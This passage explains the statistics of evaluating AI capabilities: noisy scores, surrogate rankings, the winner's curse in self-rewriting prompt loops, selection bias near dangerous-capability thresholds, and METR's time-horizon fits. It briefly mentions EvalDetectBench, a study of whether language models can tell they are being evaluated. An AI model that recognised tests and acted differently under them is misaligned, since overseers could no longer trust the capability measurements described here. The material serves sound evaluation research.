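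A standard error of 10 points is still large. Suppose a new prompt is truly 5 points better than the current one, and the two disagree on 20% of items. On a batch of 25, the new prompt scores higher only about 63% of the time. If it were 5 points worse, it would score higher, and so replace the current prompt, about 22% of the time.

Across five language models and seven benchmarks, BudgetAPO's final prompts averaged 63.5% with a limit of 250 runs, compared with 61.5% for the best of five other methods and 59.0% for the starting prompt. MIPROv2, a later version of MIPRO, averaged 61.0%, and 27% of its final prompts were more than a point worse than the starting prompt. Very large batches can use up the whole limit. GEPA, another of the methods, begins with a validation pass that takes 300 runs on most of the benchmarks, and it returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its searches.

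It is less clear that matching the batch size to the noise caused BudgetAPO's success. When Liu and colleagues replaced this matching rule with a fixed batch of 20 on one language model, the average score fell from 71.6% to 69.8%. About two thirds of that loss came from one benchmark, HotpotQA, where the score fell by 8.2 points. But all three original HotpotQA runs used the minimum batch of 10, so the rule helped there by allowing more steps, not by making the comparisons more precise. On SuperGPQA, where the rule sets larger batches, the fixed batch did slightly better.

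The rule also uses the wrong measure of noise for comparing prompts, because σ determines the error in one prompt's score, not in the difference between two scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and use σ because it is available before the new prompts exist.

### When pooling helps and when it misleads

A surrogate can estimate true rates more accurately than the raw scores in the tables because it combines results from related variants. Suppose a developer makes 40 prompts by combining 5 instructions with 8 sets of examples, and scores each prompt on its own batch of 25 items. If the effects of the instructions and the examples add up, the developer needs to estimate only 12 numbers from the 40 scores. The standard error of each prediction falls from 10 points to 5.5, as if each prompt had been scored on 83 items. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation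 between estimated and true rates rises from 0.29 with the raw scores to about 0.48 with the surrogate.

Pooling misleads when the effects don't add up. Suppose two instructions, A and B, and two sets of examples produce these true rates.

| | True rate, examples 1 | True rate, examples 2 | Additive prediction, examples 1 | Additive prediction, examples 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | 40% | 62% | 47.5% | 54.5% |
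| Instruction B | 58% | 50% | 50.5% | 57.5% |

Instruction B and the second set of examples are each better on average, so an additive surrogate ranks their combination first, but it actually comes third, 12 points below the best. Larger batches would not help, because the surrogate's predictions already use the true rates. The developer would need a surrogate that allows for interactions, such as the multivariate form of TPE in MIPRO, but that surrogate would have to estimate more from the same scores.

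*ScAn-Bench* (2026) studies methods for predicting the performance of larger models from smaller ones. One common method assumes that training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by training tokens. It predicted the best model size reliably for language models but failed for OpenCLIP models, which process both images and text, because the assumption doesn't hold for them. A simple power law fitted directly to the results worked for both.

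It is also hard to detect from few observations that a surrogate has the wrong form. Liu, Astorga and colleagues warn that even a slightly misspecified surrogate can bias which candidates the search tries next. The search then collects little data where it would reveal the mistake.

### Merged models, training settings and proxies

Some surrogates have ranked variants very well, but with far more data than a developer would normally have. In *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied merged models, which combine parts of two existing models without further training. They used mathematics problems in Japanese to evaluate 133,404 merges in which 64 weights controlled how much each layer of the two models contributed, and 40,913 merges that contained extra layers copied from either model. They then fitted boosted decision trees to 90% of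 the results.

On the remaining 10%, Kendall's tau between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, so the surrogates put 6% to 10% of pairs in the wrong order. Tau was lowest for MGSM, which has only 250 problems per language.

These figures are probably optimistic for a new search. About half the merges came from search algorithms, which test many similar settings in succession, so a random split puts close neighbours of most test merges in the training data. The surrogate for merges with extra layers also tended to overestimate performance when Akizuki and colleagues ran search algorithms on it. A search guided by predictions tends to find settings whose predictions are too high, an effect that the next section examines.

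Computing time is also a problem. Akizuki and colleagues report that evaluating one merge with a related method took about five minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the first dataset would take about 11,000 processor hours.

*ScAn-Bench* fitted surrogates to 4,524 checkpoints of language models and 8,024 checkpoints of models that handle images and text, with each set taken from about 1,000 training runs. The best surrogate predicted the loss, a measure of training error, from the model's size, amount of data and training settings. On held-out data, the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.95 for language models and 0.98 for image-and-text models. But the largest language-model runs used about 9,000 times as much compute as the smallest, and it is easy to predict that a far larger run will have a lower loss. The correlations are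 therefore weak evidence of how well the surrogate would rank runs of similar size.

Predicting beyond the observed range was harder. When *ScAn-Bench* used the surrogates to simulate experiments and extrapolated to 20 times more compute, no combination of sampling and prediction methods was best for both kinds of model. Bayesian optimization found good settings early, but random search overtook it as the budget grew. Bayesian optimization also predicted the best model size poorly because it had sampled too narrow a region. Developers may therefore need different data to predict what a larger model could do than to find the best small model.

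Another way to save compute is to try settings on a small model and assume they rank the same way on a large one. Chen and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. They checked the assumption by training Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same five random configurations and comparing the rankings on school mathematics problems. Between the two rankings, Spearman's correlation was 0.90 and Kendall's tau was 0.80.

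With five configurations, those values mean that exactly one neighbouring pair had changed places. Five of the 120 possible orders agree at least this well, so chance alone would give such a result 4% of the time. That is some evidence of a relationship, but a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The random configurations also came from a range whose highest learning rate was 200 times the lowest, so some of them probably differed a lot.

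Chen and colleagues also found that learning rates above 0.000005, near the top of the range, could look promising on the small model but cause the large one to overfit. The small model is least reliable for the settings that affect the result most, since less important settings, such as the penalty for drifting away from the original model, transferred better than the learning rate did.

### Noise between checkpoints

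The calculations so far assume that each variant has one fixed true rate, but a model's ability also fluctuates during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used results from 465 models on 30 benchmarks to study how this affects decisions. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, one 1-billion-parameter model's scores spanned 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. Adding more items would remove only the part of this variation that comes from individual answers flipping between right and wrong.

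For each benchmark, Heineman and colleagues defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models, and noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. They then used models from DataDecide, an earlier project that had trained small and larger models on 25 datasets, to check how often the dataset that produced the better of two small models also produced the better large model. Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with this share of correct decisions, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. This agrees with the formula for r, in which the ranking also depends on the ratio of s to e.

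Developers can improve the ratio with little extra compute. Averaging the last few checkpoints of both the small and large models raised the share of correct decisions from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of all 30 benchmarks. Using only the 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios raised that share by 2.6 points on MMLU.

The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with a measure of how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On competition mathematics problems, this change raised the rate at which models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset from 51% to 90%. Small models solve so few of these problems that their accuracy is mostly noise, but the probabilities still show gradual progress. The measure is useful for choosing between variants, but a developer can't compare it with a capability threshold defined by a success rate.

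### A warning from software configuration

Research outside AI evaluation suggests that a surrogate's average prediction error, which developers usually judge it by, is a poor guide to whether it will find good variants. In *Accuracy Can Lie*, Chen, Gong and Chen (2025) studied the tuning of software such as databases and compilers, where measuring one configuration can take hours. They tested 10 kinds of surrogate with 17 search methods on 29 systems. The most accurate surrogate gave the best tuning result, or the least accurate one the worst, in only 14% to 45% of cases. Under some conditions, the correlation between accuracy and tuning quality was negligible or negative in up to 97% of cases.

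The surrogates were often still useful. Methods that updated the surrogate after every measurement beat searches without one in up to 72% of cases. A surrogate fitted only once made little difference or harmed the result.

*Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Liang and Chen, 2025) offers an explanation for why a less accurate surrogate can lead to better configurations. For one system, a decision tree reproduced the real relationship between settings and performance more closely than a Gaussian process did, including its many small peaks, and searches got stuck on those peaks. The Gaussian process smoothed them away but kept the best region in roughly the right place, so searches using it found better configurations.

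Model capability may behave differently from software speed. These studies also judged surrogates by the best configuration found, but a developer checking whether any variant crosses a threshold needs accurate predicted scores as well. A smooth surrogate could lead the search to the most capable variant and still underestimate its score by several points.

### Checking a surrogate's ranking

Before relying on a surrogate, a developer can test it on variants it was not fitted to. These should differ from the fitted variants in the same way that future candidates will. If the surrogate has to predict scores for a new data mixture or a higher learning rate, the developer should hold out a whole mixture or all the variants with the highest learning rates, because a random split mostly tests predictions for variants similar to the fitted ones. The test also needs enough variants, since with 20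 held out, a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual scores has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8.

The held-out scores are noisy too, which makes a good surrogate look worse than it is. Scoring the same variants on a second, independent batch shows by how much. The square root of the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates r, the highest correlation that even a perfect surrogate could reach with one set. Suppose the two batches correlate at 0.50 and the surrogate's predictions correlate at 0.40 with a single batch. The limit is √0.50, or 0.71, and the estimated correlation between the predictions and the true rates is 0.40/0.71, or 0.57. If the two batches hardly correlate, the developer needs larger batches before it can judge any surrogate.

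The developer can also refit the surrogate to the second set of scores. If different variants then rank highest, the original ranking depended heavily on chance. Agreement between the two rankings is weaker evidence, because a surrogate with the wrong functional form can produce the same error both times, as the additive surrogate did with the four prompts.

The most direct check is to run the leading variants on fresh items. MIPRO's full scoring does not do this, because the full training set includes the minibatch questions. A developer could run the surrogate's five highest-ranked variants and five chosen at random from the rest on the same 400 new items. If any two variants disagree on 20% of items, the difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of about 1 point. A clear lead for the top five would show that the surrogate had found better variants, but not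 that it had ranked those five in the right order.

The randomly chosen variants also guard against underestimating capability, which is the more serious mistake at a capability threshold. If one of them outscores all the leaders, the surrogate has underestimated it, and the variants that the developer had planned to leave untested may include others like it.

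## Why the best-scoring variant is overrated

If a developer scores 16 variants and picks the highest scorer, it has probably picked one that was lucky as well as good. The luck doesn't carry over to new items, so the winner's score tends to be higher than its true rate. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to public leaderboards and notes that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. Each record is the highest of a growing number of scores, so luck can account for part of such a rise.

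### The size of the overstatement

Suppose the true rates of K variants follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each score has an independent error with standard error e. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). On average, the highest score is κ of these standard deviations above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 1.03 for 4 variants, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

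Only part of the winner's lead is real. The real share is h² = s²/(s² + e²), which is the square of the correlation r between batch scores and true rates in the previous section. If a variant scores x points above average, its true rate is on average h²x points above average, and the rest is luck. Therefore

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) proves a version of this relationship that also allows for errors shared by all the variants. Animal breeders use the same relationship to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

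Suppose 16 variants have true rates that average 45% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each is scored on its own 100 items, which gives a standard error of 5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 5²), or 5.4 points. The highest of 16 scores is expected to be 1.77 standard deviations above average, which is 9.5 points, so the winner scores about 54.5%. But true differences account for only 4/29 of the variance in scores (h² = 0.14), so the winner's true rate is on average only 1.3 points above the mean, at 46.3%. Its score is therefore about 8.2 points too high, which puts it above a 50% threshold that the variant has probably not reached.

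The table gives the winner's apparent and true leads over the average variant, in percentage points, when the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Items per variant | 4 variants: apparent | 4 variants: true | 16 variants: apparent | 16 variants: true | 100 variants: apparent | 100 variants: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 0.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
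| 400 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 3.1 |

Testing all the variants on the same items reduces the problem, as it did in the earlier paired comparisons. If any two variants' results differ on 20% of 100 items, the error specific to each variant falls from 5 to 3.2 points. The best-scoring of 16 variants then scores 6.6 points above average, of which 1.9 points are a true advantage. All the scores still share an error of typically about 4 points.

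Testing more candidates overstates the winner's score more, but it also raises the winner's expected true rate. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, conclude instead that it is better to take the best of a few candidates than the best of thousands. They looked for programs that alter training images so that an image classifier learns better, ranked the candidates after one pass through the training data, and retrained the leaders for 20 passes. On one dataset, the best of 6,000 randomly assembled programs reached 61% accuracy after one pass and 81% after 20. With only 10 programs, written by a language model, the figures were 47% and 87%. But if the early score is pure noise, choosing by it is choosing at random, which is no worse with 6,000 candidates than with 10 from the same source. The language model may have written better programs.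 The researchers acknowledge that they didn't run the comparison that would separate this explanation from theirs.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small selection set and replaces the current instruction if the best new version scores higher, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

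In one group of runs, Hu and Tang scored every new version on 600 items that the loop never used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task. Hu and Tang then simulated selection with small sets of items. With 16 items, the best-scoring version's true lead over the others in its generation was between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, and sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points. It made the scores look too reliable where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because it assumes a normal distribution, in which such extremes are rare.

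The gains from accepted changes are overstated more when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a rewrite makes the model 5 points worse, and the standard error of the comparison is 5 points. The loop accepts the rewrite only if random error raises the measured difference by more than 5 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases, the error averages 7.6 points, so the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points for a change that made the model 5 points worse.

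Hu and Tang also checked real loops with small selection sets. For sets of 16 items, the model used effect sizes from separate pilot runs to predict that changes accepted in the first generation would look 9.0 points better than they were. The observed figure was 9.1. Part of this agreement is luck, since the predictions were much further off on Banking77 (7.0 predicted, 12.9 observed) and on TREC with the smaller model (5.9 predicted, 1.9 observed). Each figure is based on only four to six changes.

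The main study's hypotheses and analysis plan were written before it started. The study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each rule and selection-set size. After 20 generations with 16 selection items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. In the 16-item loops on Banking77, the recorded score improved by an average of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

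Larger selection sets also sometimes led to better instructions. On TREC, the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, and the larger model's rose from 14.0 to 20.4. On the mathematics problems, the increase was not distinguishable from zero.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

The problem also affects widely used prompt optimizers. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, which rewrites instructions after analyzing failures, and MIPROv2, which searches over a fixed set of proposed instructions. The table shows each optimizer's average gain over five runs, in percentage points, measured on its own validation items and on the 600 held-out items.

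| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

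With 16 validation items, validation scores overstated GEPA's gain on TREC by 26 points and MIPROv2's gain on Banking77 by nearly 7. GEPA's published results use separate test sets, so they don't have this bias.

GEPA found about equally good instructions with 16 and 256 validation items. With the same number of runs, it could try 91 candidates on the smaller set but only 9 on the larger, which probably made up for the noisier scores. A small validation set can therefore be a reasonable way to find a strong prompt, even though the winning score is useless for comparison with a threshold. MIPROv2 tried a similar number of candidates with both sets, and choosing by the smaller set's noisier scores halved its gain on TREC.

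GEPA's largest overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted. The formula assumes unfiltered candidates, but GEPA had already used the same validation items to choose which candidates to build on.

### What reusing one test set adds

In a loop, the winner of one generation keeps its lucky score and becomes the standard for the next. A new version can replace it only by scoring higher on the same items, so the overestimate grows. In Hu and Tang's main study, the current instruction's score with 16 items was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. These figures exclude any error in the starting instruction's score. With 256 items, the average overestimate in the last ten generations was 1.7 points.

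Reusing items may also help. A current instruction with an inflated score is hard to beat, which keeps out some harmful rewrites along with some good ones. In a small experiment on TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new items for every generation. Over three runs, these loops accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when items were reused, but their final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from, so this is weak evidence that reuse helps.

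*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) describes greedy acceptance as a long series of significance tests with no correction for their number. Shawn ran similar loops with 40 reused items and checked each accepted change on 120 others. When the model's answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available, the loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on the other items. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their early runs but not in their main study, so greedy acceptance reliably produces false progress but doesn't always cause a lasting decline.

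### Correcting the winner's score

The easiest correction is *shrinkage*, which multiplies each score's distance from the average by h², as the Gaussian process did with a single score in the previous section. In the example with 16 variants, this reduces the winner's score from 54.5% to 46.3%. *SOTA or Luck?* proposes that leaderboards report scores adjusted for selection, along with the probability that each model holds each rank.

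To apply shrinkage, the developer has to estimate s² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores, which in the example gives 29 − 25 = 4. But with only 16 variants, the observed variance typically differs from 29 by about 11, so the estimate of s² could easily be 0 or 15, and h² could be anything from 0 to 0.38. Results from earlier, similar variants would improve the estimate. Shrinkage also assumes that no variant is exceptional. If one of the 16 had been fine-tuned on virology and really could solve 55% of the tasks, the correction would hide its ability.

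Testing the winner on new items avoids these assumptions. The developer picks the winner, runs it on items not used to choose it, and reports only the new score. In the example, scoring the 16 variants takes 1,600 runs. Another 400 runs of the winner on new items would increase the total by a quarter and give an estimate with no selection bias and a standard error of 2.5 points.

Hu and Tang compared both corrections on 151 loops that used 16 selection items. The table shows how far each estimate of the total gain was from the held-out gain, in percentage points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes bias and random variation.

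| Estimate of the gain | Extra runs | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection items | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Same score after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage removed most of the bias on average, but under greedy acceptance it still left errors of between −8.5 and +5.8 points for particular combinations of model and task. It corrects a version's lead over the others in its generation, so it can't remove luck that they all share from being tested on the same reused items. Testing on 64 fresh items took a tenth of the resources used by the search and did much better, but an error of 5.7 points was still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2.

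Fresh items remove the selection bias only once. If the winner does badly on them and the developer goes back to choose another variant, the items become part of the selection process and the bias returns.

If no new items are available, the developer can choose the winner on half of the existing ones and score it on the other half. Splitting the 100 items evenly lowers the winner's expected true lead from 1.3 to 1.0 points and gives its new score a standard error of 7 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a method that repeats the split ten times and averages the results to try to waste less data. The paper tests SIREN on prompts for 11 language models, using mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The winner's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and search method.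 For mathematics prompts chosen by random search, that score correctly indicated whether tuning beat the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value uses SIREN's rule for weighting the candidates. Under that rule, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only 11% more weight, so both SIREN and the reference are close to the average of the shortlisted prompts. Part of the gap between the winner's score and the reference may therefore be a real advantage over the other prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences reflect both estimation error and differences between reporting rules. A developer that will release one particular variant needs that variant's true rate, which it can estimate directly by scoring the variant on fresh items.

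### Stricter rules for accepting changes

Another approach is to demand stronger evidence before accepting each change. Shawn's method, PACE, is a *sequential test*, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Like McNemar's test, it counts only the items on which the new version and the current one disagree. PACE starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the new version at each disagreement, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. It accepts the change if the stake reaches 20.

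If the new version is no better, each bet is fair at best and the expected stake never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks. This protection applies to each change separately, so a loop that tests 80 useless changes could still accept four of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of several versions before the test, or reusing the items across generations, voids the guarantee.

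PACE needs at least eight wins to accept a change, and 11 if there are two losses. In the earlier example, the two checkpoints disagreed on only 7 of 40 tasks, so PACE could not have accepted the second checkpoint even if that checkpoint had won all seven.

Shawn tested PACE by giving the model a harmful instruction whose removal raised accuracy by more than 50 points. PACE removed the instruction in every run and made no other changes, while 30% to 42% of greedy acceptance's changes were false. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE, but almost any test would with such a large effect. When the available gain was smaller, about 18 points, PACE kept 14.

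Hu and Tang's results are less encouraging for stricter rules. Their main study compared the final held-out accuracy of three such rules with that of greedy acceptance. With 16 items, a Bayesian rule based on pilot runs ended 2.1 points lower on average, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower. Select-then-confirm chooses a change on half of the items and requires it to win again on the other half. Neither average difference was statistically significant, and the study could have missed an improvement of less than about 3 points from the Bayesian rule. McNemar's test at the 5% level rejected nearly every change on TREC, so it ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for one model and 12.3 points below for the other. In earlier runs on TREC with 16 items, a betting test similar to PACE accepted no changes, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, the betting test gained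 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8.

When Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with 16 fresh items each, greedy acceptance lost 0.47 points per decision and the Bayesian rule gained 0.28. The Bayesian rule's advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because the current instruction's inflated score already made greedy acceptance less likely to replace it. Developers can therefore keep a simple search rule, as long as they measure the final variant on fresh items.

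### Which way the bias points at a threshold

The winner's curse can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on what the developer selects. The calculations in this part come from the formula, not from experiments.

Suppose a developer tests one model with 16 elicitation setups and reports the highest score. With the same numbers as before, the developer reports 54.5% for a setup whose true rate is 46.3%. This overestimate errs toward caution and could trigger safeguards that the model doesn't need.

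Retesting the apparent winner on fresh items corrects its score but tends to underestimate what the model can do at its best. The truly best setup has an expected rate of 45 + 1.77 × 2 = 48.5%, but the developer often won't have picked it, so a retest of the apparent winner averages 46.3%, about 2 points too low. An attacker with time to try many setups might find the better one. The developer could retest the top five setups instead of one, or keep a safety margin below the threshold.

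*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says elicitation should find the capability that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. It describes putting in more effort than the attacker as conservative, but probably too conservative. How much caution to add is a matter of judgement, but an inflated score is a poor way to add it, because the size of the inflation depends on the number of setups and items, which have nothing to do with the attacker.

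*EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can tell that they are being evaluated, uses different items to choose a setup and to measure its performance. For each model, the researchers searched all of the more than 21,000 possible sets of up to five probe questions from a list of 20 and kept the set that worked best on calibration items. They then measured that set's performance on held-out items, which removes the selection bias from the final score.

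The bias is more dangerous when the developer selects for a low score. Suppose a developer has 16 equally useful versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest score on a test of dangerous capability. If their true rates average 55%, the lowest score averages 45.5%, but that version's true rate averages 53.7%. The developer would conclude that the model is below the 50% threshold when it is probably above it.

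The same thing can happen without a deliberate choice among versions. A developer who keeps adjusting and retesting a model until it passes is selecting the first low score. Suppose five adjusted versions still have a true rate of 55%, and each attempts a new set of 40 tasks. Any one version has a 21% chance of scoring below 50%, but there is a 69% chance that at least one of the five will.

If the developer picks the version for its usefulness instead, its dangerous-capability score has no selection bias as long as the errors in the two tests are unrelated. Otherwise, the version needs a second test before release. A version with a true rate of 53.7% would score at least 50% on 400 new items about 93% of the time, so the retest would usually show that the first score was too low.

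## Reading a capability level from a fitted difficulty curve

A developer can set a threshold at a level of task difficulty, rather than at a success rate on one suite of tasks, and test how hard tasks must be before the model starts to fail. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide from an AI security company, describes the general method. The evaluator groups tasks by difficulty, runs the model several times on each task, and plots the success rate at each difficulty level. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls over a middle range of difficulty, and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen beforehand, such as 10%.

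### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's *50% time horizon*, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with no prior knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. The horizon is not how long a model can work alone, and models usually work several times faster than humans on tasks they can complete.

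The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. It is the logistic curve of item response theory, except that the logarithm of human time replaces the estimated difficulty and the slope belongs to the model instead of the item. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

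horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two values imply a slope of 0.59, which gives the rest of the curve.

| Required success rate | Human task length for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19 seconds |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours |
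| 20% | 123 hours |
| 10% | 480 hours |

The 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. Doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. Moving from a 50% success rate (even odds) to an 80% success rate (4-to-1 odds) therefore requires halving the task's length more than three times.

The task suite cannot measure the horizons at either end of the table. METR declines to report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. At Irregular's example rate of 10%, the horizon would be 480 hours, but the suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

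When the curve is shallow, a small error in the success rate also causes a large error in the horizon. The 40-task test in the earlier examples has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Near the 50% point, an error of that size changes this horizon by a factor of about 1.7.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. For Opus 4.6, the interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted in Understanding AI, has stressed how noisy the measurement is.

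The main reason is that the suite has few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 take a human 16 hours or more. In a review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR thinks the improvement is probably genuine.

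Older models show the same sensitivity. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its horizon was estimated at 59 minutes because it solved none of those that take two to four. At the time, the suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours.

More runs of the same tasks would not help much, because most of the variance is between tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

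The human times on the horizontal axis are uncertain too. METR pays professionals to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody completes the task, a researcher estimates its length. METR found that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of 4.

These errors don't simply cancel out, because the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be too high, for the same reason that the best-scoring variant is overrated. The horizons of the strongest models are therefore probably too long. When METR capped every task at 8 hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%. METR also tried adding artificial noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizon grew, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%,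 to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The published intervals don't include this source of error.

### The shape of the curve

METR also recalculated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, but the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit poorly, and the fitted curve becomes flatter. For a model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the 50% horizon. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. Careless mistakes on easy tasks can therefore make a strong model look more capable at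 the 50% level and less capable at the 80% level.

METR corrected a similar mistake in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak models, the penalty had made the estimates too low.

The choice of curve affects the estimate even when the fit contains no mistake. METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and smoothing methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. These changes mostly stay within the published interval for Opus 4.6, but only because that interval is so wide. Of the curves METR tested, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted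 results on task families left out of the fit.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The refitted horizons also predicted held-out results better.

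### Models beyond the hardest tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, evaluators need tasks it usually solves and tasks it usually fails. A suite is *saturated* when the strongest models fail too few of its tasks to locate that point. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% point at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The lower end of the interval is more trustworthy because the suite contains tasks about that long. The upper end comes from extending the fitted curve to tasks nearly twice as long as METR's longest.

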